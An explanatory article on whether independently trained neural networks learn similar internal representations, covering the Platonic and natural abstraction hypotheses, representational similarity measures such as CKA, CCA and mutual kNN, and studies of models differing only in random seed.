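# Divergence between the representations of independently trained neural networks

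## What do people mean when they say that independently trained models converge or diverge?

Artificial neural networks are the programs behind today's image classifiers, translation systems and chatbots. Developers choose a network's general structure, fill it with random numbers and let an automatic procedure adjust those numbers until the program does its task well. Two teams working separately end up with quite different numbers, and since the mid-2010s researchers have been asking whether the two programs still come to organise their inputs in the same way. Some think that good models are all moving towards one shared description of the world, while others stress the differences that remain. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because "the same way" has several meanings.

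### Networks, representations and independent runs

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list, with one number, called an activation, for each of the layer's artificial neurons. The weights, which are numbers adjusted during training, determine how the new list depends on the old one. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, defines a representation as the output of a layer partway along the chain. Running N inputs through the network up to a layer with D neurons produces a table of N rows and D columns. Each row is a vector of one input's activations, which can be pictured as a point in a space of D dimensions. Researchers use "representation" for both a single row and the whole table.

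Within one network, the distances between these points are meaningful. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) gives the example of a language model whose vector for "dog" lies near those for "pet", "bark" and "furry" and farther from the one for "molasses". Raw coordinates have no shared meaning across networks, because the seventeenth neuron of one model has no special relation to the seventeenth neuron of another. Researchers instead compare how the points relate to each other within each model. They give both models the same words, such as dog, cat, wolf and jellyfish, and check whether the four points form a similar shape in each. Both models will probably place jellyfish far from the other three, but they may well differ on whether dog is closer to cat or to wolf. Ilia Sucholutsky of New York University described the method to Quanta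 Magazine as "measuring the similarity of similarities".

Two training runs can differ in architecture, training objective, training data or random seed. The architecture is the number and size of the layers and how they are connected. The training objective is the quantity that training is meant to improve, such as how well the network predicts an image's label or the next word of a text. The random seed is the number that fixes the initial weights and usually also the order of the training data.

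*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines two models as independent if their initial weights came from separate random draws. Models can meet this definition even if both learned from the same data or one learned to imitate the other's outputs. A fine-tune is not independent of its parent, because it starts from the parent's finished weights and trains further. The relationship can still be detected after long training. Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models sharing the architecture of Llama 2, an openly released language model, and their tests identified all 69 related pairs, even though one of the related models had trained on a further 750 billion tokens (word fragments) after leaving its parent. They also traced the layers of the smaller Llama 3.2 models back to Llama 3.1-8B, which shows that models of different sizes can be related. Similarity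 between related models is not evidence of convergence, because they began in the same place.

Independently trained models may still share an architecture, an objective and a large amount of training text from the internet. Any of these could make their representations similar.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the best-known claim of convergence. They argue that networks with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of data, such as images or text) are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name alludes to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and the models supposedly recover the world that produced them.

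The hypothesis has two parts. The first is that strong models become alike, which earlier work called the "Anna Karenina scenario" after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike. The second is that they converge on a model of the world rather than, say, a shared quirk of their training sets. One could accept the first part and doubt the second. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what the representations converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) offers a more modest reading, in which models share a statistical account of whatever structure generates their observations. It argues that even a high similarity score does not establish what a representation is about.

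Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best available solution. And networks lean towards simple solutions, the more so, they suggest, the bigger they are. They add a mathematical argument for an idealised world made of discrete events. Some networks learn by telling pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. For two observations a and b, such a network ends up with vectors whose inner product (a standard measure of similarity between vectors) equals, up to a constant,

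log [ P(a | b) / P(a) ],

which measures how much more often a turns up near b than it does in general. Now suppose that every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. Then two pictures occur together exactly as often as the two matching descriptions do, the formula returns the same values for both, and a network trained on pictures arrives at the same table of similarities as a network trained on text. The one-to-one assumption carries the whole argument.

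Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places and found that models which solved more of 19 test tasks also resembled one another more. Their best-known experiment compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images for the former and the images' captions for the latter. For each image-caption pair, they listed the ten nearest neighbours in each model's space. The score, mutual kNN with k = 10, is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. Since nobody knows in advance which layer of one model should match which layer of the other, they scored the pairs of layers and kept the highest result. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbourhoods agreed with those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Agreement was highest for CLIP, a vision model trained on captioned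 images, and it fell when CLIP was trained further on plain image labels.

The score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, or fewer than two shared neighbours in ten. Ten neighbours picked at random from the other 1,023 items would score about 0.01, so 0.16 is well above chance for any single pair of layers. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the score is low and leave open whether the gap is noise or a set of major differences still to explain. They claim a trend, so models can "converge" in this sense even if their similarity is low at every model size tested so far. Two models can also be very similar without becoming more so. Re-analyses such as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) and *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) examine whether the trend holds up.

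Huh and colleagues concede other limits too. No sentence fully conveys what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and no image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", so a vision model and a language model can agree only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share. Consistent with this, longer and more detailed captions raised the agreement. Robotics had shown no comparable convergence, and a system built for one narrow purpose may do better with shortcuts that ignore most of reality. The result also depends on the measure. The trend was very weak under centred kernel alignment (CKA), which takes all pairs of inputs into account and not only close neighbours. Huh and colleagues defend their focus on close neighbours by arguing that exactly how far apart two models place an orange and Bill Gates may not matter.

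Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, who has advised three of the four authors, thinks they are wrong. He told Quanta Magazine that Wikipedia's images and captions carry very similar information by design, while most of what people encounter in the world is harder to translate between images and text. Phillip Isola, the senior author, replied in effect that science looks for universals, so cases of agreement explain more than cases of disagreement. That is a fair reason to choose agreement as a research topic, but the disagreements still matter for judging how far the agreement extends.

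### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The second claim is older and broader, covering learners in general. John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), explained it on a podcast, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022). First, the physical world favours certain abstractions, or high-level summaries, and many different kinds of mind will converge on roughly those. Second, they are mostly the ones humans already use. Third, they consist mostly of information that still matters far from its source.

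The third part explains the first. Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, in *Natural Abstractions*, illustrate it with a mouse fleeing a cat. The movement of each hair on the cat is lost in noise before it can affect the mouse, but the cat's position and direction do affect it, so almost any creature in the mouse's position would track them. The three also specify that different learners need only learn subsets of a common set of abstractions, so a concept missing from one model is not by itself a counterexample. For example, one system may track how fast a gear turns and another its temperature. Similarly, a person who has never seen snow lacks the concept but would acquire it from a few examples.

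Neural networks are a useful source of evidence because people can inspect their internals and each independent training run is a fresh trial. If the world's structure determines the summaries, separate runs should keep arriving at the same ones, and Wentworth told AXRP that one should then be able to find them inside networks. If every run arrived at different summaries, that would count against the first part of the hypothesis. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) cites the Platonic experiment as a sign that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations.

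Their own theorem, however, uses a different criterion from matching neighbourhoods. They consider two agents that make identical predictions but may explain them by different hidden variables. A hidden variable is "natural" if it accounts for everything the parts of a system have in common and can be determined from any one part alone. Temperature is natural for a gas in equilibrium, since it can be determined from any large chunk and, once it is known, one chunk gives no further information about another. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if one agent uses a natural variable, it can always be computed from the other agent's variables, provided that these also account for what the parts share. The theorem guarantees this translation but implies nothing about which inputs lie close together in either agent's representation.

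One objection to inferring a shared world from shared representations is that the systems themselves are alike. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that this likeness is almost entirely why systems converge on the same abstractions. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* takes a middle position, comparing the convergence to that of sharks and dolphins, which have similar shapes because they faced similar pressures. On this view, the convergence is real but could break under a different architecture or training regime. One measurement gives the objection some support. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a CKA similarity of 0.864 between language models with random, untrained weights, which cannot reflect knowledge of the world, and only 0.612 between trained ones.

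### Geometry, features and behaviour

Two models can differ in geometry, features or behaviour. Geometry is how a model arranges inputs, and mutual kNN and CKA measure how similar it is between two models. A feature is a direction or single neuron that responds to one identifiable property of the input, so two models differ in features when they encode different properties. Huh and colleagues cite work on "Rosetta Neurons", which respond to the same pattern across a range of vision models, as an example of models sharing features. Two models differ in behaviour when they get different inputs wrong. For example, two classifiers that are each right on 900 of 1,000 images may fail on the same 100, or on two sets of 100 with no image in common.

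An invented example shows how much these meanings can differ. Four models process pictures of a dog, a cat, a wolf and a jellyfish. The dog and the cat are pets, and both wear collars. Each model represents a picture by two numbers, and its last layer uses them to determine whether the model answers "dog".

| Model | First number | Second number | Dog | Cat | Wolf | Jellyfish | Answers "dog" if | Answers "dog" for |
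|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | canine: 1, else 0 | pet: 3, else 0 | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | first + second/3 > 1.5 | dog |
| B | canine: 3, else 0 | pet: 1, else 0 | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | first/3 + second > 1.5 | dog |
| C | canine: 1, else 0 | pet: 3, else 0 | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | second > 1.5 | dog, cat |
| D | canine: 1, else 0 | collar: 3, else 0 | (1, 3) | (0, 3) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | first + second/3 > 1.5 | dog |

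Models A and B encode the same two properties and give the same answers, but their geometry differs. In A, the dog is at distance 1 from the cat, its nearest neighbour, and at distance 3 from the wolf. In B, these distances are swapped. None of the four animals has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so mutual kNN with k = 1 would be zero. A and C have identical representations but behave differently, because C's last layer ignores whether the animal is a canine. A and D have the same geometry and behave the same way on all four pictures, yet they encode different properties. This difference shows only when a fifth picture is added, of a pet dog without a collar. A places it with the dog, while D places it exactly where the wolf is and gives the wrong answer. So neither a low neighbourhood score nor a perfect one is enough to tell whether two models encode the same properties of the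 world.

The step from A to B is one case of a general result. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) analyse linear networks with two layers of weights, where the output is y = W₂W₁x and the hidden representation is W₁x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, leaves the output unchanged but can stretch and shear the representation arbitrarily. They chose weights for which the hidden representations of a set of items traced the outline of an elephant, and the network still placed every item correctly in a hierarchy of categories.

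Such solutions exist, but training does not necessarily find them. Wentworth similarly conceded on AXRP that a system could encrypt everything on the way in, decrypt it on the way out and behave perfectly even though its internals looked like noise. He guessed that real learners avoid this because training favours solutions that survive small disturbances. In their simple networks, Braun and colleagues found that robustness to noise in the weights forces the representation into a geometry that reflects the task, whereas robustness to noise in the inputs and good performance on new data leave it free. Simulations of more realistic, nonlinear networks suggested the same.

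Conversely, whether similar representations imply similar behaviour depends on the definition of similarity. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) counts two representations as similar when they serve equally well for reconstructing the input, and proves that they then serve equally well for every task derived from the input. Models A and C are consistent with this result, since C's two numbers could support A's answers, but C's last layer uses them differently. Something like this may happen in practice. *Convergence Without Understanding* examined language models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found their representations most alike in the layers that process the input, before the models compute an answer. The similarity was greatest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed.

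## How is the similarity of two representations measured?

Any measure of similarity has to disregard some differences, such as the arbitrary numbering of a network's neurons. Researchers disagree about whether two representations should also count as the same when one is a rotated copy of the other, when one is a stretched copy, or when only the close neighbours of each point match. The survey by Klabunde and colleagues treats this as a choice of transformations. Two representations are equivalent if some permitted transformation turns one into the other, and a suitable measure gives the same score before and after that transformation. Much of the difference between measures is in which transformations they permit.

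### Five measures

Suppose that two models process the same N inputs. X is the first model's table of activations, and Y is the second's. Each table has a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and each column's mean has been subtracted from its entries. ‖M‖ is the overall size of a table M, defined as the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Linear CKA is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

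Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models by how each relates the same N inputs to one another. The inner products between every pair of inputs within a model form an N-by-N table. CKA treats each model's table as one long list of numbers and measures the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so it reaches 1 when they are proportional. Rotating all of a model's points leaves the inner products unchanged, and rescaling the points multiplies them all by the same factor, so neither affects the score, but stretching the points in one direction does. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed CKA for comparing networks and showed that it weights each direction by its variance in both models. If the points in both models spread ten times as widely along one shared direction as along another, the first direction has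 a hundred times the variance in each model and ten thousand times the weight in the score.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It lists the distances between all N(N − 1)/2 pairs of inputs in each model and correlates the two lists:

RSA = correlation of d_X(i, j) with d_Y(i, j), over all pairs i < j.

With straight-line distances, RSA gives the same result if all the points are rotated, rescaled or shifted together. Many users correlate the ranks of the distances instead of the distances themselves, and then any change that keeps the distances in the same order also leaves the result the same.

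The Procrustes distance takes a more literal approach. It rotates or reflects one cloud of points until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measures the gap that remains:

d² = min ‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖\*,

where the minimum runs over all rotations and reflections Q, and ‖·‖\* is the sum of a table's singular values (the amounts by which it stretches space along its main axes). Rotation therefore has no effect. Rescaling does, so researchers often scale both tables to size 1 first, and d² then runs from 0 for a perfect match to 2.

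Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is more permissive. It looks for a weighted sum of the first model's neurons and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. It then looks for further such pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones. With D neurons in the narrower model this gives D correlations, and a common score is the average of their squares:

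CCA = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρ_D²) / D.

Because the weights can take any values, CCA is unaffected by invertible linear maps, meaning any stretching, shearing or mixing of the neurons that could be undone. This is reasonable because the network's next layer could also undo such a map. Kornblith and colleagues object that such maps do affect training, since in simple cases a network learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most. They also prove that once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, a measure with this invariance generally cannot distinguish one representation from another, because some weighted sum of the neurons will reproduce any list of numbers, one per input. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), a later variant, gives more weight to the correlations that account for more of one model's activity.

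Mutual kNN, the measure behind the Platonic representation hypothesis, uses no distances beyond those needed to find each input's neighbours:

mutual kNN = (1 / Nk) · Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)|,

where N_X(i) is the set of the k inputs nearest to input i in the first model, and the bars count the shared members. It ignores rotation, rescaling and, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* notes, any other change that preserves these sets. Even the order within a set is irrelevant. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the example of bending all distances by a curve that keeps their order: every neighbour set survives, but CKA can fall.

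### Two pairs of models, five verdicts

For example, model A might place six items on a line in three close pairs, while model B keeps each pair together but swaps the second and third pairs.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Position in B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| A minus its mean (10.5) | −10.5 | −9.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
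| B minus its mean (10.5) | −10.5 | −9.5 | 9.5 | 10.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product of the last two rows | 110.25 | 90.25 | −4.75 | 5.25 | −4.75 | 5.25 |

In both models, every item's nearest neighbour is its partner, so mutual kNN with k = 1 is exactly 1. Each model has only one column, so CKA reduces to the square of the summed products of the two models' values, divided by the product of their sums of squares. The products add up to 201.5 and each model's squares add up to 401.5, so CKA = 201.5² / (401.5 × 401.5) ≈ 0.25.

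The mutual kNN score also depends heavily on k. With k = 2, each item's second neighbour differs between the two models, so the score drops to 0.5, compared with 0.4 expected by chance.

The animal example in the previous section shows the reverse pattern. Models A and B encoded the same two properties, but A stretched the pet direction and B stretched the canine direction. The table compares the two cases.

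| Measure | Ignores | Animals | Six items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | rotation, rescaling | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| RSA (correlating the distances) | rotation, rescaling | −0.38 | 0.37 |
| Procrustes d² (0 is a perfect match, 2 the maximum) | rotation; rescaling if the tables are first scaled to size 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| CCA (mean squared) | any invertible linear map | 1 | 0.25 |
| Mutual kNN, k = 1 | any change that keeps the neighbour sets | 0 | 1 |

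CCA scores the animal models as identical and the six-item models as rather different, while mutual kNN does the reverse. CKA gives the two cases nearly the same score, although one involves a simple stretch and the other a rearrangement. The details of a method also matter, since correlating ranks instead of distances changes the RSA score for the animals from −0.38 to 0.50. With only four animals and six items, these figures just illustrate the formulas. The scores disagree because the measures compare different properties of the representations, not because of calculation errors.

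Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity*, describe a general version of the six-item case, in which moving a whole tight cluster leaves mutual kNN at 1. They also construct an opposite failure, in which two clusters of k items lie very far apart and some of the items within one cluster trade places. This changes which items in that cluster are close to each other, but CKA stays near 1 because the gap between the clusters dominates it. Mutual kNN with k − 1 neighbours stays at exactly 1, since each item's neighbour set is the rest of its cluster. Their alternative measure picks three items at random and checks whether the same one of the first two is closer to the third in both models. A perfect score on this test is equivalent to perfect mutual kNN at every k from 1 to N − 2.

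A few extreme points can also distort the scores. When Soares and colleagues displaced 2% of the points in a set of 10,000 image representations, CKA and mutual kNN fell towards zero as the displacement grew. They attribute the fall in mutual kNN to finding neighbours by inner product, which can make one very long vector a neighbour of almost every point. Huh and colleagues guarded against this in the Platonic experiment by capping unusually large activations and scaling every vector to the same length. They also found that most of the measures they tried ranked pairs of their 78 vision models in much the same order, so the conflicts seen in small examples may be less severe in practice.

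### Tests with a known answer

One way to choose between measures is to test them on a problem with a known answer. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different random seeds. For each layer of one copy, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another copy, which should be the layer at the same depth. CKA identified the correct layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 11.1% for PWCCA and 10.6% for CCA with squared correlations. CKA did not have this advantage on a translation network that used the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. On that network, every measure did better than chance, and CCA was among the best.

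*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) describes a related test on pairs of 12-layer BERT language models that differed only in random seed. The test compared each layer of one model with every layer of both. Measured by PWCCA, the seventh layer of one model was further from the seventh layer of the other than from any other layer of its own model. Measured by CKA, it was closer to its counterpart in the other model than to the fourth or tenth layer of its own. The Procrustes distance gave an intermediate result, distinguishing layers once they were four or five layers apart.

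Ding and colleagues tested whether CKA and other similarity measures respond to damage. They took BERT's last layer and removed its principal components (the directions of variation, ranked by variance), starting with the smallest. They counted the damage as detectable once the distance from the intact layer exceeded the usual distance between two models trained from different random seeds. They also trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to predict a sentence's sentiment from the remaining components. On the intact layer the probe was right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

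| Measure | Components removed before the damage was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA still rated the damaged layer as closer to the original than another seed's layer would be, even after the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. This happened because CKA weights directions by variance, so it depends almost entirely on the few with the most variance, and the sentiment information was partly in the others. CCA instead gives too much weight to noise in minor directions.

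In these tests, both research teams assumed that a good measure would find models with different seeds similar, but whether such models are similar is part of the debate over convergence. If researchers prefer CKA because it rates separately trained networks as similar, they cannot then treat a high CKA as independent evidence that the networks are similar. Ding and colleagues recognised that the assumption needed refining, and replaced it with a comparison against behaviour. They tested whether pairs that a measure rates as further apart also differ more in accuracy on some task.

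Among 100 BERT models that shared their initial training and differed only in the seed of their final training, the distance between two models' representations correlated moderately with the gap in their accuracy. The models were tested on sentences designed to catch reliance on shallow word overlap, and their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The rank correlation was 0.57 for PWCCA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. Some of PWCCA's sensitivity to seed, which had looked like a defect, therefore reflected real differences between models. When the seed of the initial training varied too, every measure did poorly, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.24 on a test about antonyms and 0.03 to 0.12 on one about numbers. Averaged over the language tests, the correlation was highest for Procrustes (0.58), followed closely by CKA (0.56) and PWCCA (0.54).

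Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, extended this approach to 24 measures and six tests, using models of text, images and graphs (networks of linked items). Two of the tests compare similarity scores with the models' overall accuracy or their predictions on individual inputs. Three use groups of models that the researchers trained differently, some on partly random labels, some on data with an artificial clue to the answer, and some on altered copies of the inputs. A good measure should give higher scores to models from the same group than to models from different groups. The last test checks whether layers further apart within one model receive lower similarity scores.

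The table gives results first for BERT, which classifies the sentiment of film reviews, and then for ResNet18, which classifies images into 100 kinds of object. The first two rows and the last row are rank correlations. In the other three rows, 1 means the measure separates the groups perfectly. Neighbour overlap here is the Jaccard similarity, which is closely related to mutual kNN. It is the number of shared neighbours divided by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists together.

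| Test | CKA | RSA | Procrustes | PWCCA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | −0.06 / 0.36 | −0.23 / 0.06 | −0.14 / 0.21 | −0.33 / −0.02 | 0.17 / −0.11 |
| Difference in individual predictions | 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.44 / 0.12 | 0.40 / 0.24 | −0.32 / 0.13 | 0.54 / 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.48 / 0.75 | 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.81 | 0.35 / 1.00 |
| Artificial clue | 0.38 / 1.00 | 0.47 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.32 / 0.99 | 0.64 / 1.00 |
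| Altered training inputs | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.61 / 0.98 | 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.39 / 0.79 |
| Order of layers | 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.55 | 1.00 / 0.11 | 0.96 / 0.55 |

No measure was best in every case. Across all the models and datasets in the benchmark, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs, while neighbour overlap ranked first for vision. PWCCA ordered BERT's layers perfectly but almost completely failed to order ResNet18's. Results also depended on how the data were prepared. Scaling the tables to size 1 before computing the Procrustes distance lowered that measure's score on BERT's random-label test from 0.86 to 0.49.

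The first two rows matter most for the question of convergence. For models that differ only in seed, similarity of representations barely predicted differences in accuracy and only moderately predicted differences in individual answers. Finding out whether two models make the same mistakes requires a separate measurement of their outputs. The benchmark's makers acknowledge that they can control how a model is trained but not what it learns, so two models in the same group may differ internally.

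### From geometry to decodable information

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, make similarity scores easier to interpret by relating them to what one can do with the two representations. They define a task as a list of target numbers, one for each input. For each model, they find the linear readout, a weighted sum of neurons, that best reproduces the targets, with a penalty that keeps the solution small. The two models agree on the task to the extent that their best readouts produce similar outputs. Averaging this agreement over random tasks and normalising it gives exactly linear CKA if the penalty applies to the weights, and exactly the mean squared CCA if it applies to the outputs.

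The six items show what a low value means in these terms. When items lie on a line, a readout followed by a yes-or-no decision divides them at a single point. In model B, dividing the line at 15 separates items 3 and 4 from the rest. No single dividing point can do that in model A, because those two items are in the middle. A simple readout can therefore extract different information from the two models, even though their nearest neighbours are identical.

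The average is over random tasks, and most random assignments of numbers to inputs are of no interest to anyone. Two models could agree on every task that people care about and still have mediocre average agreement, or have high average agreement and disagree on one important task. Harvey and colleagues therefore suggest also comparing models on chosen tasks.

They also prove that a small Procrustes distance d, after suitable scaling, guarantees a small average difference between readouts. The reverse does not always hold, because many small discrepancies can add up to a large difference in shape with little effect on a typical readout. For two tables of similarities that each have total variance 1, the average squared difference between readouts lies between d⁴/R and (4d² − d⁴)/R, where R is roughly the number of dimensions over which the two tables differ. At d² = 1, halfway to the maximum,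 this average is between 0.5 and 1.5 if R is 2, but between 0.02 and 0.06 if R is 50.

All of this concerns information that a *linear* readout can extract. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* gives a looser standard that considers only what information a representation holds about the input. By that standard, the two models in each of the small examples are equivalent, because each model gives every item its own position, and an item's position in one model is enough to look up its position in the other. Kornblith and colleagues consider such a standard too weak to be useful for networks. Some networks lose no information from one layer to the next, so all of their layers would count as the same even though the later ones hold the result of much more processing.

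### What high and low scores justify

A high score means that two representations are similar, on the inputs tested, in the properties the measure captures. For CKA, this is the broad layout, such as which large groups of inputs are far apart. Representations with a high CKA may still differ in the arrangement within a group or in the information in minor directions. A high mutual kNN score means that inputs have the same close neighbours in both representations, but the groups may be positioned differently. A high CCA score means that a linear map can recover much of one representation from the other, provided that there are far more inputs than neurons. A small Procrustes distance is the strongest evidence of similarity, because it implies both a similar overall shape and similar linear readouts. None of these scores shows that individual neurons or features match, and all need to be compared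 with what unrelated representations would score by chance.

A low score means that the models differ in something the measure captures, which may be unimportant. The animal models had a CKA of only 0.22 and no nearest neighbours in common, even though stretching two axes would have turned one into the other. A low CCA means that no linear map relates the models closely, so stretching cannot explain the difference, but the mismatch may lie mostly in minor, noisy directions. Mutual kNN may be low only because k is small relative to the number of inputs. *Back into Plato's Cave* added further valid matches for each item and found that mutual kNN with a fixed k fell tenfold, while RSA and CKA on the same models stayed stable.

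A low similarity score does not show that two models behave differently. However, according to the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, two models with clearly different outputs must have different representations at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole gap. Different measures can also support different conclusions about the same models without contradiction. Huh and colleagues found a clear trend under mutual kNN and a very weak one under CKA. Both results could be accurate if the representations of larger models share more close neighbours while their overall layouts remain different.

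## Do models that differ only in random seed learn the same representation?

Two models with different objectives or architectures almost always have different random seeds too, so part of the distance between them would exist even if the rest of their training had been identical. The distance between models that differ only in seed is therefore the baseline, and only the excess over it can be attributed to the objective or architecture. Ding and colleagues used this baseline in their test of damage to BERT. The baseline is also evidence about convergence, because it would be zero if the data and the task fully determined the representation.

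### Ten copies of one image classifier

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, measured the baseline by varying only the initial weights. They trained ten copies of each of two small image networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories, and showed every copy the same images in the same order. Accuracy was nearly equal among copies of the same network, at 84.4 to 85.9% for the nine-layer network (All-CNN-C) and 77.6 to 79.0% for the seven-layer one (All-CNN-7).

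Mehrer and colleagues tested the copies on 1,000 new images, 100 from each category. At every layer of each copy, they computed the distance between the two images in each of the 499,500 possible pairs. They then compared two copies by squaring the RSA correlation, which gives the share of the variation in one copy's distances that the other copy's distances account for. The copies were very similar in the first layer and became less similar with depth. Shared variance fell to 44% in the last layer of All-CNN-C, equivalent to a correlation of 0.67, and to 71% in All-CNN-7. In ten copies of AlexNet, a larger network trained on the ImageNet photographs, it was lowest in the first fully connected layer, at 62%, and rose to 84% in the layer before the output.

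To put the 44% difference in context, the team also trained networks on completely separate sets of images from the same categories. Changing the initial weights altered the representation about as much as changing the training images did.

The representations differed mostly in how they arranged images within a category. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the 100 images of each category and compared only the distances between the ten averages, the copies of All-CNN-C shared 88% of the variance in the last layer. Distances between images of the same category agreed far less, probably because the training objective rewards separating trucks from ships but hardly constrains where one truck lies among the other trucks. Agreement was highest after the first pass through the training data and declined as accuracy rose, so getting better at a task need not bring two runs closer together. This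 is compatible with the trend that Huh and colleagues reported, which compares finished models of different ability.

Dropout, which switches off a random share of the neurons at each training step, reduced the differences. With 60% of neurons switched off, shared variance rose from 44% to 64.7%, and to 67.8% when dropout stayed on during testing and the researchers averaged ten measurements. At 80%, the shared variance of the category averages fell from 88% to 74%. The choice of distance measure mattered about as much as dropout. The 44% figure comes from correlation distance, which compares the pattern of activations in two vectors and ignores their overall strength. With straight-line distance, shared variance was 74% for the same layer of the same networks.

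*Visual perception of liquids* (2020) found closer agreement using a different measure, CKA. It compared 100 copies of a network whose judgements closely matched those of people. The copies differed in both initial weights and data order, yet their activity was very similar, with a CKA score just below 1 in the first layer. The first-layer result fits the one from CIFAR-10, but the two studies are harder to compare in later layers because a high CKA can hide disagreement within categories. A seed baseline therefore applies only to the layer, measure and type of network used to obtain it. Mehrer and colleagues advise neuroscientists who use networks as models of the brain to study groups of copies, because one copy may match brain data partly by chance.

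### The freedom that a linear output layer leaves

Models trained from different seeds can represent the same data differently and still give the same outputs. Braun and colleagues showed that a network's output weights can undo any invertible matrix V applied to the representation they receive. The training loss depends only on the outputs, so it is the same for every V, however much data there is.

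Shi and colleagues worked out what does determine V in one simple case, the linear autoencoder. An encoder E compresses an input x into a shorter vector Ex, and a decoder W tries to rebuild the input as WEx. If training proceeds in infinitely small steps (an idealisation called gradient flow), the quantity

C = EEᵀ − WᵀW

never changes from its initial value.

The case of a single number shows why this matters. The encoder multiplies its input by e and the decoder multiplies the result by w, so any pair with we = 1 rebuilds the input perfectly. Training keeps e² − w² at its starting value c. Substituting w = 1/e gives

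e² − 1/e² = c, and therefore e² = (c + √(c² + 4)) / 2.

A run that starts with c = 0 ends with e² = 1, while one that starts with c = 1.5 ends with e² = 2. The training data do not appear in the formula.

With more dimensions, the same formula applies to each eigenvalue of C. Suppose the representation has two dimensions, and C has eigenvalues 0 and 0 in one run and 1.5 and −1.5 in another. The first run leaves lengths unchanged in both directions. The second multiplies squared lengths by 2 in one direction and by 0.5 in the other, so it stretches the representation twice as much in one direction as in the other. If the inputs vary equally in both directions, the CKA between the two runs is only 0.86, although both rebuild every input equally well.

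Shi and colleagues prove that two training runs started from independent random weights have a CKA below 1 with probability one. They also bound the probability that the CKA is close to 1, and this bound does not depend on the training sample. With more data, the runs converge on which input directions they keep, but not on how far they stretch them.

Weight decay, a common technique that adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss, removes this freedom. In the one-number case, e² + w² is smallest when e² = w², whatever the starting weights were, so every run ends with the same stretch. Forcing the decoder to mirror the encoder has the same effect, and very small starting weights have nearly the same effect. In experiments without any of these, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours, distances or CKA at any finite sample size, and none of 500 did in the limit of infinite data.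 With weight decay, pairs agreed reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples.

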